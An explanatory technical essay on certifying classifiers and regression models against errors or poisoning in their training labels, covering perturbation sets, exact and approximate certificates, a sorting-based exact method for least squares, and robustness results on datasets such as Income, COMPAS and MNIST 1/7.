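# Exact and approximate certification of classifiers against changes to their training labels

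## What a label-robustness certificate proves

A supervised learning algorithm builds a model from examples that already have answers, called labels, such as whether an email is spam, whether a borrower repaid a loan, or how much an employee earns. Some labels are wrong because annotators make mistakes, or because employers underpay women and the payroll data record those salaries. An attacker with access to the data may also change labels on purpose, which security researchers call label poisoning or label flipping. Certification against label changes uses a mathematical proof to establish whether such errors could alter a given prediction. The proof, called a certificate, covers every change to the training labels within a stated limit and assumes that the features, the inputs that describe each example, stay the same.

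*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) gives the example of a company that uses a regression model to set the pay of new hires. The model offers Alice $60,000. The company suspects that the salaries it trained the model on reflect a gender pay gap and other irregularities, but it doesn't know which salaries are wrong or by how much. It wants to know whether Alice's offer would stay about the same if the model were retrained on corrected data. It can't test this directly because it doesn't have the corrected data, but it can consider every version of the salaries that the corrected data might turn out to be and check whether training on any of them would change her offer by more than a small amount. If none would, her offer would stay about the same whichever version is correct.

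The trouble is that each label vector (the full list of training labels) gives a different model. With n binary labels, of which at most k may be wrong, the number of label vectors is

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k),

where C(n,i) counts the ways to choose i labels out of n. For n = 1,000 and k = 5 the sum is 8,291,875,042,451. At one retraining per millisecond that is about 263 years of work, to cover errors in half a percent of a small dataset. With ten classes each wrong label has nine possible replacements, and the count rises to roughly 4.9 × 10¹⁷. With salaries it is infinite. Retraining on a random sample of label vectors doesn't settle the matter either, since the harmful ones may be rare and still do a lot of damage: Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, found a single flip that cuts the accuracy of one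 neural network by 50% on the Karate Club network, a small social network that serves as a standard test case.

A proof of label robustness has to account for training, because changing the training labels can change the learned function. A better-known kind of certificate covers an adversary who alters the input to a trained model, for instance by changing a few pixels of an image. The model stays fixed in that case, so the proof only has to cover how one known function responds to the altered input.

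### The perturbation set

Before anyone can prove something about all allowed label changes, somebody has to write down which changes those are. Let y = (y₁, …, yₙ) be the given labels. Meyer and colleagues let each label move within its own interval and limit how many labels may move at all:

B(y) = { ỹ : ỹᵢ lies between yᵢ + lᵢ and yᵢ + uᵢ for every i, and ỹᵢ differs from yᵢ for at most k values of i }

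with lᵢ ≤ 0 ≤ uᵢ, so that the given labels always belong to the set. This is the perturbation set. A tiny case from Meyer and colleagues shows its shape. Take two labels, y = (3, 4), let each move by up to 1, and set k = 1. The set then contains (a, 4) for every a from 2 to 4 and (3, b) for every b from 3 to 5, which together draw a plus sign in the plane. Both (4, 4) and (3, 5) belong to it, but their midpoint (3.5, 4.5) changes two labels and falls outside. The set is therefore not convex, and non-convex sets are in general the hard ones to optimise over.

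Label flips are a special case. If the labels are 0 and 1, a 0 may change by any amount from 0 to 1, and a 1 by any amount from −1 to 0. These intervals also allow labels such as 0.4, which no annotator would record, but the extra label vectors do not change the worst case for a linear method, because it always occurs at an end of the interval. With more than two unordered classes (cat, truck, frog), intervals make no sense, so the set contains all label vectors that differ from y in at most k places.

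The intervals also let the analyst say *whose* labels are in doubt. To model a pay gap, one can let each woman's salary rise by up to $2,000 and hold each man's fixed. This is a judgement and no theorem will make it. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, point out that a pay gap can mean that women earn too little or that men earn too much, and that the two readings give different perturbation sets. The choice can decide the outcome. On a dataset where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, they allowed 12% of the training labels to change. With no restriction on which ones, not a single test prediction was robust. When only White people's positive labels could change, more than 60% were, and when only Black people's negative labels could change, more than 95% were. (The 95% owes a good deal to arithmetic: fewer than 2% of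 the records belong to Black people, so there was little left to change.)

For real-valued labels, some change in the output is nearly unavoidable, so the analyst sets a tolerance ε. The prediction is robust if every model that B(y) can produce gives an output within ε of the original. In one example from Meyer and colleagues, raising a single training salary by $10,000 moves a prediction from $85,720 to $90,956. They show that this is the worst available change, so the prediction is robust at a tolerance of $6,000 but not at $1,000. For class labels, the prediction is robust if none of these models changes the decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, a score can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the decision.

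### Lower bounds, upper bounds and exact answers

The true radius of a test point is the largest number of training-label changes that can never alter its prediction, which is one less than the smallest number that can. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the true radius, and may equal it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses different terms for the same mathematics, reserving "certified radius" for the true radius and calling any lower bound on it a certificate.

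A certification method is *sound* if it never declares a prediction robust when some label vector in the perturbation set would change it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that never certifies anything is sound. A method is *exact*, or complete, if it is sound and also certifies every robust prediction. When an exact method does not certify a prediction, some label vector in the perturbation set changes that prediction, and many exact methods return such a vector. An *approximate*, or incomplete, method is sound but may fail to certify some robust predictions, so a prediction it does not certify may still be robust.

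Suppose that the smallest harmful change to some prediction involves 8 flips, though nobody knows this yet. An approximate method proves that no 4 flips can do it. Separately, an attack finds 11 flips that do. On a number line, with S for "no harmful vector with at most this many flips", H for "a harmful vector exists" and a question mark for what is still open:

```
Flips allowed      0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10  11  12
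Proof and attack   S   S   S   S   S   ?   ?   ?   ?   ?   ?   H   H
Exact method       S   S   S   S   S   S   S   S   H   H   H   H   H
```

The proof shows that the smallest harmful change is at least 5, and the attack shows that it is at most 11. A better attack lowers the upper bound, and a tighter proof raises the lower bound. An exact method makes the bounds meet, giving the true radius of 7.

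Published work has confused the two bounds. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, studied the removal of training examples, but the same reasoning applies to label changes. They wanted the smallest number of observations whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. A popular tool, ZAMinfluence, searches for such a set of observations, and the size of the set it finds is an upper bound on that number. A study of incarceration in the American South after the end of Jim Crow treated the tool's output as a lower bound and reported that at least 19% of its data would have to be removed before its conclusion changed. Freund and Hopkins found that removing a set of under 6% was enough. For a study of democracy and reported economic growth, they lowered the figure from 5% to about 3%. They could not prove a useful lower bound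 for either dataset, so the true figures may be smaller still.

Lower bounds are harder to prove than upper bounds because they must hold for every possible set of points, including those nobody has examined. Freund and Hopkins obtained matching upper and lower bounds on seven trials of microcredit, each a simple regression on one yes-or-no treatment. But on 1,000 artificial data points with four features and a strong linear trend, the same optimisation software could not prove any lower bound, although a different method then showed that at least 10% of the points would have to be removed. A poor lower bound may therefore reflect the proof technique rather than the fragility of the data. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) points out that search methods can find candidate subsets but can't certify that none exists. It presents an algorithm that produces certificates for econometric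 datasets with hundreds of dimensions.

One can also fix the number of changes and bound the size of their effect. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) analyses an algorithm that does this for regression. It computes lower and upper bounds on the largest change in a coefficient that removing k observations can cause, and these bounds hold without any assumption about where the data came from. For label changes, the upper bound is the certificate, because it rules out any larger effect.

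This gap between bounds matters most when comparing models. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that incomplete certificates are looser for some models than for others. If model A has a larger certified radius than model B, A may be more robust or may just have a tighter certificate, an ambiguity that exact certificates remove.

### Exact for which model?

Even an exact certificate holds only for the model class, training procedure and perturbation set that its proof covers.

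The training procedure is the easiest of these to overlook. Meyer and colleagues assume a fixed, deterministic learning algorithm, which includes preprocessing the data and choosing settings on a held-out portion of the training set. This definition is right but demanding, because an exact certificate for a regression with a fixed regularisation strength (the setting that restrains how closely the model follows its data) doesn't cover a company that would choose the strength afresh after correcting the labels. Their 2022 paper lists related limits: the proof applies to the closed-form least-squares solution and not to gradient descent, and it doesn't directly apply if the company reweights the data to make the model fairer. The exact results of Sabanayagam and colleagues hold for neural networks of infinite width, which real networks can only approximate, though wide ones come close.

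A certificate also does not show that a prediction is correct. A model can misclassify someone and continue to do so under any five changes to the training labels. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a given number of label changes. Meyer and colleagues worry about "fairwashing", in which an organisation presents a certificate as evidence that a decision is trustworthy even though the perturbation set was badly chosen.

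A refusal to certify also needs careful interpretation. At 1% label error, 49.3% of the test predictions in the income dataset were not robust. For each of those people, someone targeting that person's prediction could change it by altering 1% of the labels. Random mistakes at the same rate would be expected to change far fewer predictions. The worst case is clearly the right standard when an attacker may have changed the labels. When the errors come from tired annotators, it is a conservative standard, but it doesn't require a model of how annotators make mistakes.

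### One test point or the whole test set

The certificates discussed so far are sample-wise, meaning that the worst-case labels may differ between test points. But the company trains its model once, so an attacker who wants to change many predictions must use a single altered label vector. A label flip that changes one prediction may not change another.

A collective certificate bounds the number of test predictions that any one label vector within the adversary's budget can change. Suppose the adversary can flip one training label, and flipping label 3 changes only the prediction for one test point, while flipping label 8 changes only the prediction for another. Neither point gets a sample-wise certificate, but no single flip can change both predictions. Counting sample-wise failures takes a sum of maxima, whereas the collective certificate takes the maximum of a sum, which is never larger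 and often much smaller. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers, Sabanayagam and colleagues let the adversary flip 20% of the training labels. Sample-wise certification found no robust predictions for any of the graph networks they tried, while collective certification found more than 40% of predictions robust for every network they plotted.

Both numbers are valid, but they serve different purposes. Alice wants to know about her own prediction, and she can't learn from a collective bound whether she is among the 40%, because different label vectors may leave different people's predictions unchanged. The collective bound is useful to someone responsible for the whole system.

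### What "approximate" can mean

The literature uses "approximate" for at least three things, and only two of them yield certificates.

A sound enclosure replaces the set of all models that the perturbed labels could produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. A common choice is a box, which gives each model parameter a minimum and a maximum. If every parameter setting in the box gives the same prediction, so does every model the perturbed labels could produce. The box also contains settings that no label vector produces, and if one of those changes the prediction, the method can't decide whether the prediction is robust. It can therefore fail to certify a robust prediction, but it never certifies a non-robust one. This is what "approximate" means in the definitions above.

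Other guarantees hold with high probability. The exact results for infinitely wide networks carry over to finite ones in this way. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a bound under which the outputs of a network of width w differ from those of its infinite counterpart by at most order (ln w)/√w, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in w. Such a guarantee is still a certificate, provided that the probability refers to random choices inside the method (here, the network's random starting parameters) and not to an assumption that label errors occur at random.

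Influence functions are something else. They estimate, from a derivative at the trained model, what retraining would do. Let θ be the fitted parameters, ℓ the loss on one example, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If the labels in some set S change from yᵢ to yᵢ′, the estimate is

θ(new) − θ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · Σ [ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ) − ∇ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ′, θ) ], summed over the examples in S.

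Influence functions require no retraining and treat the contributions of separate labels as additive, so searching for a harmful set of label flips takes little computation. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, estimate the effect of each flip on one test prediction, sort the flips by the size of their effect, and add up the effects until the predicted probability crosses the threshold. This takes a fraction of a second per test point. When they relabelled the chosen examples and retrained, the prediction changed in 51% to 87% of the cases where the algorithm had found a set, depending on the dataset and the features. The test is harsh because the search stops as soon as the estimate reaches the threshold, which leaves no room for error. However, the model was regularised logistic regression, which is about as favourable a case as influence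 functions get outside least squares.

If retraining on the changed labels flips the prediction, the number of changes is a valid upper bound on the smallest number needed, and anyone can check it. Influence functions don't provide a lower bound. On a loan dataset, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues found no set of label changes that flipped the prediction for 39% of test points, but this doesn't certify those predictions, because the algorithm could have missed a set that exists.

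Influence functions can also make fragile predictions look robust. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compared influence-function estimates with actual retraining for logistic regression on image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The estimates were typically too small, and badly so when the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples. Anyone who underestimates the effect of each change will overestimate how many changes it takes to alter a prediction. Rubinstein and Hopkins attribute the error to the Hessian, which changes when an example is removed but which the influence function holds fixed. This explanation doesn't apply directly to relabelling, because in logistic regression the Hessian at the fitted parameters depends on the features and the fitted probabilities but not on the labels. However, the curvature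 still changes once the parameters start to move, and a derivative at the starting point misses this.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that influence functions often match retraining poorly for neural networks, although they should do well when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) traces much of the error to the assumptions that retraining begins from the finished parameters instead of from scratch and that the original training had fully converged.

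For least-squares regression, the derivative is exact when only labels change. The loss is quadratic and its Hessian doesn't depend on the labels, so each prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the training labels, and we can calculate the exact effect of any set of label changes from the weights.

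## Exact answers for linear models

Least-squares regression chooses the parameters θ of a linear model so as to minimise the sum of squared differences between the model's outputs and the training labels. Let X be the matrix of features, with one row per training example, and y the vector of labels. Provided no feature is a linear combination of the others, there is a single best choice of parameters:

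θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The prediction for a test point x is xᵀθ. In their 2022 paper, Meyer and colleagues regroup this product so that the labels stand by themselves:

prediction = z·y, with z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

The vector z has one entry for each training example and depends only on the features. If label yᵢ rises by one unit and nothing else changes, the prediction rises by zᵢ. The entry zᵢ = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ roughly measures how much training example i resembles the test point, so Alice's salary offer depends most on the salaries of people like her. It tends to be large and positive for similar examples, near zero for unrelated ones, and negative for examples on the opposite side of the data.

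Only the training labels y are uncertain, so certification doesn't require retraining the model. It is enough to compute how far a weighted sum can move when at most k of its n terms change.

### Sorting the labels

Suppose that someone wants to push the prediction up. Label i can change by any amount from lᵢ to uᵢ, where lᵢ ≤ 0 ≤ uᵢ. If zᵢ is positive, the best move is to raise the label by the full uᵢ. If zᵢ is negative, the best move is to lower it by the full amount. The most that label i can add to the prediction is therefore

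ρᵢ = zᵢuᵢ if zᵢ ≥ 0, and ρᵢ = zᵢlᵢ if zᵢ < 0,

which is never negative. The algorithm of Meyer and colleagues computes ρᵢ for every label, sorts the results and adds the k largest to the original prediction. This gives the highest prediction that any label vector in the perturbation set can produce. Exchanging uᵢ and lᵢ in the formula gives the most that each label can subtract, and the same procedure then finds the lowest prediction. If both extremes lie within the tolerance ε of the original, the prediction is robust.

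Their worked example has y = (3, 4), z = (−1, 2) and k = 1, with each label free to move by 1 in either direction. (One dataset that produces these weights has a single feature with the values −1 and 2, no intercept, and a test point at 5.) The original prediction is −3 + 8 = 5. Lowering the first label by 1 would add 1 to the prediction and raising the second by 1 would add 2, so the algorithm raises the second, which gives the labels (3, 5) and a prediction of 7. To minimize the prediction, it lowers the second label instead, which gives (3, 3) and a prediction of 3. The range is therefore [3, 7]. The prediction is robust at a tolerance of 3 but not at a tolerance of 1, because the labels (3, 5) change it by 2.

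Taking the k largest effects is a greedy choice, and greedy choices often fail in combinatorial problems because the value of one choice depends on the others. Here they can't fail. Take any label vector ỹ in the perturbation set and let S be the set of labels it changes, of which there are at most k. Then

z·ỹ − z·y = Σ zᵢ(ỹᵢ − yᵢ) over S ≤ Σ ρᵢ over S ≤ the sum of the k largest ρᵢ

The equality holds because the unchanged labels cancel. The first inequality holds because no label can add more than its own ρᵢ, and the second because S has at most k members and no ρᵢ is negative. So no label vector in the set gives a larger total than the algorithm's. The algorithm's label vector reaches that total and belongs to the set, so the certificate is exact. The only property of least squares that the proof needs is that the effects of separate label changes add up. In 2023 Meyer and colleagues also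 wrote the same maximisation as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, but solving it took far longer than sorting.

The sorted list also yields the smallest harmful number of changes. The search goes down the list, changing one label at a time, and stops when the prediction leaves the tolerance. It runs once upwards and once downwards, and the length of the shorter run is the smallest harmful k. The changes made in that run produce a harmful label vector. If both lists run out before the prediction leaves the tolerance, no number of changes within the intervals is harmful.

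For regression, whether a prediction is robust doesn't depend on the recorded labels, because they cancel out of z·ỹ − z·y. If every salary may be wrong by up to $5,000, a company could therefore work out which offers are robust before seeing any salaries. Meyer and colleagues also prove that the scale doesn't matter, so doubling both the intervals and the tolerance changes no verdict.

### Class labels

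One can build a classifier by fitting the labels 0 and 1 as numbers and predicting class 1 when the output exceeds 0.5. The intervals also contain fractional labels, but the method is still exact because the algorithm either leaves a label unchanged or flips it from one class to the other.

The recorded labels do matter for classification, both because they fix the score's distance from the cut-off and because they decide which way each label can move. A made-up case with five training examples shows the calculation:

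| Training example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight zᵢ | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Fall in the score if flipped | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | none |

The score is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.90, so the prediction is class 1. Flipping the fifth label would raise the score, so it doesn't help change the prediction to class 0. Flipping the fourth label lowers the score to 0.55, which leaves the class unchanged, and flipping the first as well lowers it to 0.25. The smallest harmful change is two flips, so the true radius is 1.

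### How many predictions survive

Meyer and colleagues applied the exact method to three classification datasets in 2022 and added a fourth in 2023. MNIST 1/7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens. The version of the FolkTables project's Income dataset used here has 26,153 training records from Wisconsin. COMPAS has 4,936 training records on criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica analysed. The 2023 addition, the Loan Application Register, records whether US mortgage applications succeeded. The table gives the percentage of test predictions that no set of label flips of the stated size can change.

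| Share of training labels flipped | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 98.3 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 |
| COMPAS | 96.2 | 91.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 6.7 |
| Loan Application Register | 93.9 | 88.1 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 33.7 | 16.2 | 0.4 |
| Income | 91.1 | 81.4 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 1.7 |

Because the method is exact, the remaining predictions in each cell are known to be fragile, not just uncertified. On Income, 18.6% of test predictions are already fragile when 0.25% of the training labels can change, which is about 65 labels out of 26,153. Meyer and colleagues conclude that using a linear classifier on this dataset is questionable unless one is very confident in the labels. That seems fair, although some fragile predictions are unavoidable, because a model whose predictions never changed with the labels would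 have learned nothing from them.

These percentages count stable predictions whether or not they are correct, so they are not certified accuracies. The difference is small for MNIST 1/7, where the model's best accuracy is 98.9%, but large for the mortgage data, where the best accuracy is 61.9% and many of the stable predictions may be wrong.

Dataset size also affects robustness, but not for every dataset. When Meyer and colleagues cut COMPAS to a random fifth of its records, the share of robust predictions at 0.5% label error fell from 81.5% to 49.8%. (Their main results give 85.2% for the full dataset.) The same cut made no visible difference to Income, perhaps because a fifth of Income is still larger than the whole of COMPAS. On synthetic data with 1,000 points, 67.0% of predictions were robust with three features and 58.5% with five, even when a fifth of the labels could flip. Meyer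 and colleagues suspect that such data are easy because the classes follow a simple linear pattern without real-world noise. If so, tests on synthetic data will overstate how robust linear models are in practice.

In the regression version of Income, the model predicts a person's exact income, and a prediction is robust if it moves by no more than $2,000. The rows below show how far each incorrect income may be from its true value, in either direction, and the columns show how many incomes may be incorrect.

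| Largest error per label | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| $2,000 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 91.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 73.3 | 35.2 |
| $4,000 | 91.2 | 84.2 | 69.2 | 35.7 | 14.2 | 0 | 0 |
| $6,000 | 85.9 | 61.1 | 15.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $8,000 | 80.1 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 69.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

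Because only the ratio of error to tolerance matters, the last row also covers errors of $5,000 at a tolerance of $1,000. The rates fall sharply as the share of labels that may be wrong grows. With errors of up to $10,000, 69.6% of predictions are robust at a share of 1%, 3.6% at 2%, and none at 3%. Classification rates decline more gradually, probably because the test points differ in how far their scores are from the cut-off. In regression, all test points have the same tolerance and differ only in their weights, so many stop being robust at about the same share of wrong labels.

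### Paying for robustness with accuracy

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared error, λ times the sum of the squared parameters, which keeps the parameters small. The solution becomes

θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the labels, now with z = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, so the sorting algorithm and its proof carry over unchanged. Both papers print −λI, which must be a slip. With a minus sign the formula doesn't minimise the penalised error, and for some values of λ the inverse doesn't exist. The effect that they report, that a larger λ makes predictions more robust, also fits the plus sign.

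In the two-label example, which has a single feature, XᵀX = 5, so setting λ = 5 halves both weights, to (−0.5, 1). The range of predictions narrows from [3, 7] to [1.5, 3.5], and the prediction itself halves from 5 to 2.5. The model is more stable but fits its data worse.

Ridge regression helps in classification because it shrinks the weights unevenly. The shrinkage is strongest along the directions in which the training features vary least, which are also where the unpenalised formula gives individual labels the most influence. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would not help. With labels coded as −1 and 1 and a cut-off of 0, halving every weight halves both a prediction's distance to the cut-off and the amount each flip can move it, so the same flips still change the class.

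Meyer and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by raising λ until the model's accuracy had fallen by a set amount. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were robust after each drop in accuracy.

| Accuracy given up (percentage points) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7, 1% of labels flipped | 84.4 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 96.9 |
| MNIST 1/7, 5% flipped | 13.1 | 37.2 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
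| Income, 1% flipped | 50.7 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 81.0 |
| Income, 5% flipped | 1.7 | 3.6 | 16.9 | 25.7 |
| COMPAS, 1% flipped | 72.8 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| COMPAS, 5% flipped | 6.7 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 30.3 |

On MNIST 1/7, giving up two points of accuracy raises the robust share at 5% from 13.1% to 87.0%, but it also nearly triples the error rate, because accuracy starts at 98.9%. On Income, accuracy starts at 76.5%, so the same loss increases the error rate relatively little, and the robust share at 1% rises substantially. On COMPAS, the same loss brings almost no gain at 1%.

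Choosing λ only to maximise the share of robust predictions can make it too large. With a high enough λ, a model makes nearly the same prediction for every input, which is very robust but not useful. In *Learning from Uncertain Data*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured both the robust share and the worst-case test error of a model that predicts the fuel consumption of cars, allowing errors in features as well as labels. The robust share kept rising with more regularisation, but the worst-case error was generally lowest at a small positive λ of about 0.02.

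### Errors confined to one group

If an analyst trusts some labels, she sets lᵢ = uᵢ = 0 for those examples. Their ρᵢ is then zero, they drop to the bottom of the sorted list, and the proof still holds. If she suspects that past discrimination gave some women wrongly negative labels, she can let each woman's 0 rise to 1 and fix all other labels. The certificate then covers every way of correcting up to k of those labels, and it remains exact. Meyer and colleagues (2023) call this "promoting" the disadvantaged group. The alternative is "demoting" the advantaged group by changing some of its positive labels to negative.

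Confining the errors raises the overall share of robust predictions, by up to 30 percentage points on the mortgage data, but some groups gain more than others. In Wisconsin, where 92.7% of the Income records belong to White people and 2.6% to Black people (the 2023 paper's table gives 2.6%, but its text gives under 2%), Meyer and colleagues let only Black people's labels change. The robust share rose greatly for White people and barely moved for Black people. In Georgia, where 23.9% of the records belong to Black people, it rose considerably for both groups. Across five states and both framings, the group whose labels stayed fixed gained more. This may be because the weights make a person's prediction depend most on the labels of similar people, so if the doubtful labels belong to one group, most of the doubtful predictions will too.

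Gaps in robustness between groups appear even when any label may be wrong. The 2022 paper reported small racial gaps in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, where Black people make up about 24% of the records, and large ones in Oregon and Wisconsin, where they make up 1.4% and 2.6%. It proposed that better representation leads to greater robustness, and found in artificial data that predictions for a group became less robust as its share of the data shrank. The 2023 paper, by contrast, found significant gaps by race or gender in most of the same five states. Predictions were more robust for Black people in Georgia and Louisiana, and drastically more robust for White people in Oregon. They were more robust for men than for women in every state except Wisconsin, sometimes by over 20%.

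Representation can't be the whole explanation, and COMPAS is the clearest evidence. Black defendants are the largest group in that dataset, with 51.4% of the records against 34.2% for White defendants. At low error rates their predictions are more robust. When 0.75% of labels may flip, 81.2% of Black defendants' predictions are robust, against 74.8% of White defendants'. At 2% the order is reversed, with 40.3% against 56.6%, and at 5% the figures are 1.3% and 17.7%. When Meyer and colleagues balanced the two groups at half each, robustness rose for White defendants and on average did not change for Black defendants. Distance from the cut-off probably matters as well. If a model puts most of a group far below the cut-off, their predictions will be hard to change, but that robustness does not obviously benefit them.

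The method lets its user choose whose labels are in doubt, which is its most useful feature and the easiest to abuse. A company could get a high certified rate by declaring that only a small group's labels were in doubt, and every proof would still be correct. Meyer and colleagues warn about this kind of fairwashing. They acknowledge that their own choices reduce race and gender to two categories each and rest on what they call folk wisdom about bias, and they ask readers to treat the demographic results as toy examples. The right response is to publish the perturbation set with the certified rate, and ideally to have people who know how the labels were produced choose that set.

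### Dataset multiplicity

The 2023 paper treats label errors as part of a wider framework that Meyer and colleagues call dataset multiplicity. The framework treats a dataset as one of many that might have existed if people had collected or recorded the information differently, or if society had treated people differently. The analyst describes this set of datasets, and the learning algorithm turns it into a set of possible models.

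Datasets can differ in more than their labels. A kitchen scale may be off by up to 5 grams, which makes a feature uncertain. Men on dating sites overstate their height by about half an inch on average, and women by about a sixth of an inch, so the plausible range of true heights depends on gender. A survey may have missed up to 20 members of a minority, so the possible datasets include every way of adding them. The framework covers all of these cases, but Meyer and colleagues solve it exactly only for linear models with label errors. They say an exact solution is currently impractical even for models as simple as decision trees.

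They also discuss what to do when a person's prediction isn't robust. The system can abstain and pass the case to a human, or it can give the person the most favourable outcome in the range. The second option fails when the model is allocating something scarce, since there won't be enough for everyone whose range includes a favourable outcome. A third option is to randomise among the possible models, so that the same arbitrary dataset doesn't exclude the same people everywhere.

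For future work, they would rather measure what proportion of the reasonable datasets changes a prediction than extend exact worst-case answers to more complicated models. That would address the main objection to worst-case analysis, which is that it treats one disastrous label vector among trillions the same as a million of them. It would also require judging how likely each dataset is, which worst-case analysis does not.

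### Where sorting stops working

Gradient descent, which improves the parameters in small steps instead of solving for them, need not be excluded when the loss is squared error and the number of steps, step sizes and starting point are fixed. Each step changes the parameters by an amount that is linear in the labels, so the prediction is still a constant plus a weighted sum of the labels. The weights differ from z, but sorting still finds the worst case. The same is true for regression with fixed example weights and for kernel regression, which replaces the features with a measure of similarity between examples.

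Sorting fails if the labels affect the weights, as they do when the company uses the suspect labels to choose λ or select features, or applies a fairness correction that reweights people according to their labels. Meyer and colleagues suggest that their results also apply to neural networks, because one can often regard a network as an encoder, which turns raw input into features, followed by a linear layer. The certificate covers the whole classifier if the encoder comes from elsewhere and stays fixed and the last layer is fitted by least squares, but not if the suspect labels were also used to train the encoder.

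Logistic regression, which is more commonly used for yes-or-no labels, fits a curve that turns the weighted sum of features into a probability, and its parameters are not a linear function of the labels. Meyer and colleagues tested whether label vectors that harm least squares also harm logistic regression, using 100 test points from each of two datasets. The smallest harmful vectors changed the logistic prediction for 18% of the points on MNIST 1/7 and 4% on Income. With 5% of the labels flipped, the prediction changed for 98% and 5% of the points. So on Income, the exact worst case for least squares is nearly harmless to logistic regression. This shows how little we can learn about one training method from a certificate for another, but it doesn't show that logistic regression is safe on Income, since the flips weren't chosen to attack it.

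A guarantee that covers linear classifiers in general, however the company trains them, might avoid the problem. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study a version of this in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. They look for the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and also puts the test point in the attacker's chosen class. For one handwritten 0, two flips are enough to allow a classifier that predicts 4.

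Finding this number is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The proof by Gupta and colleagues starts from a classic hard problem, finding the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. They create one negative training example per node and one positive example per link, arranged so that the test point can change class only if, for every link, the link's own label or that of a node at one of its ends has flipped. The attack with the fewest flips then gives the smallest set of nodes. As published, the proof works only for classifiers without an offset term. With an offset, setting every weight to 1 and the offset to −2 fits all the labels and gives the test point the attacker's class without any flips. The problem is still hard with an offset, because solving it once for each class of the test point would find the linear classifier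 with the fewest training errors, which is itself a well-known hard problem.

An ordinary sort solves the label-flip problem for a known least-squares fit, because each label vector leads to one model and each flip has a fixed effect whatever else changes. The problem becomes intractable when the training method is unknown, because the search then runs over all linear classifiers and whether a flip helps depends on which others go with it. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute bounds on the number of flips needed. For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper bound, they train a classifier on the data plus many copies of the test point with the desired label, and count how many original examples it gets wrong. On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the lower bound averages 87 flips and the upper bound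 2,542. The average lower bound is below one flip on 11 of their 15 datasets.

Even a tight lower bound of this kind would not be a certificate for a particular learner. It applies to the number of flips needed before a linear classifier can fit every altered label, but real training methods tolerate some errors on the training data. Least squares may therefore change its prediction after far fewer flips.

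The other major limit is the assumption of clean features. In the least-squares formula, labels appear only as a factor at the end, but features also appear inside the inverse (XᵀX)⁻¹. Changing a feature therefore changes every weight, and because the weights are ratios of polynomials in the features, the effects of separate errors can't simply be summed. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* lists certification against small changes to the features as an open question, along with certification of logistic regression. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) drops the linear model and assumes only that the true function changes no faster than a known rate as its input changes. It then guarantees a range for each prediction when an adversary may corrupt up to b training examples. Zhu and colleagues keep the linear model and allow errors in both features and labels, but their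 method is not exact, because it computes a set that contains every possible model and may include others.

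## Enclosing all the linear models that could have been learned

The sorting method computes a new set of weights z for every test point. That is fine for Alice's single salary offer, but a lender may score applications all day without knowing the applicants in advance. It may want an answer for each applicant without going back to thousands of training records. Meyer and colleagues therefore offer a second method, sound but approximate, that bounds the models instead of the predictions. It does most of its computation once, before any test point arrives, and then checks each point against a short list of numbers.

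### One interval per coefficient

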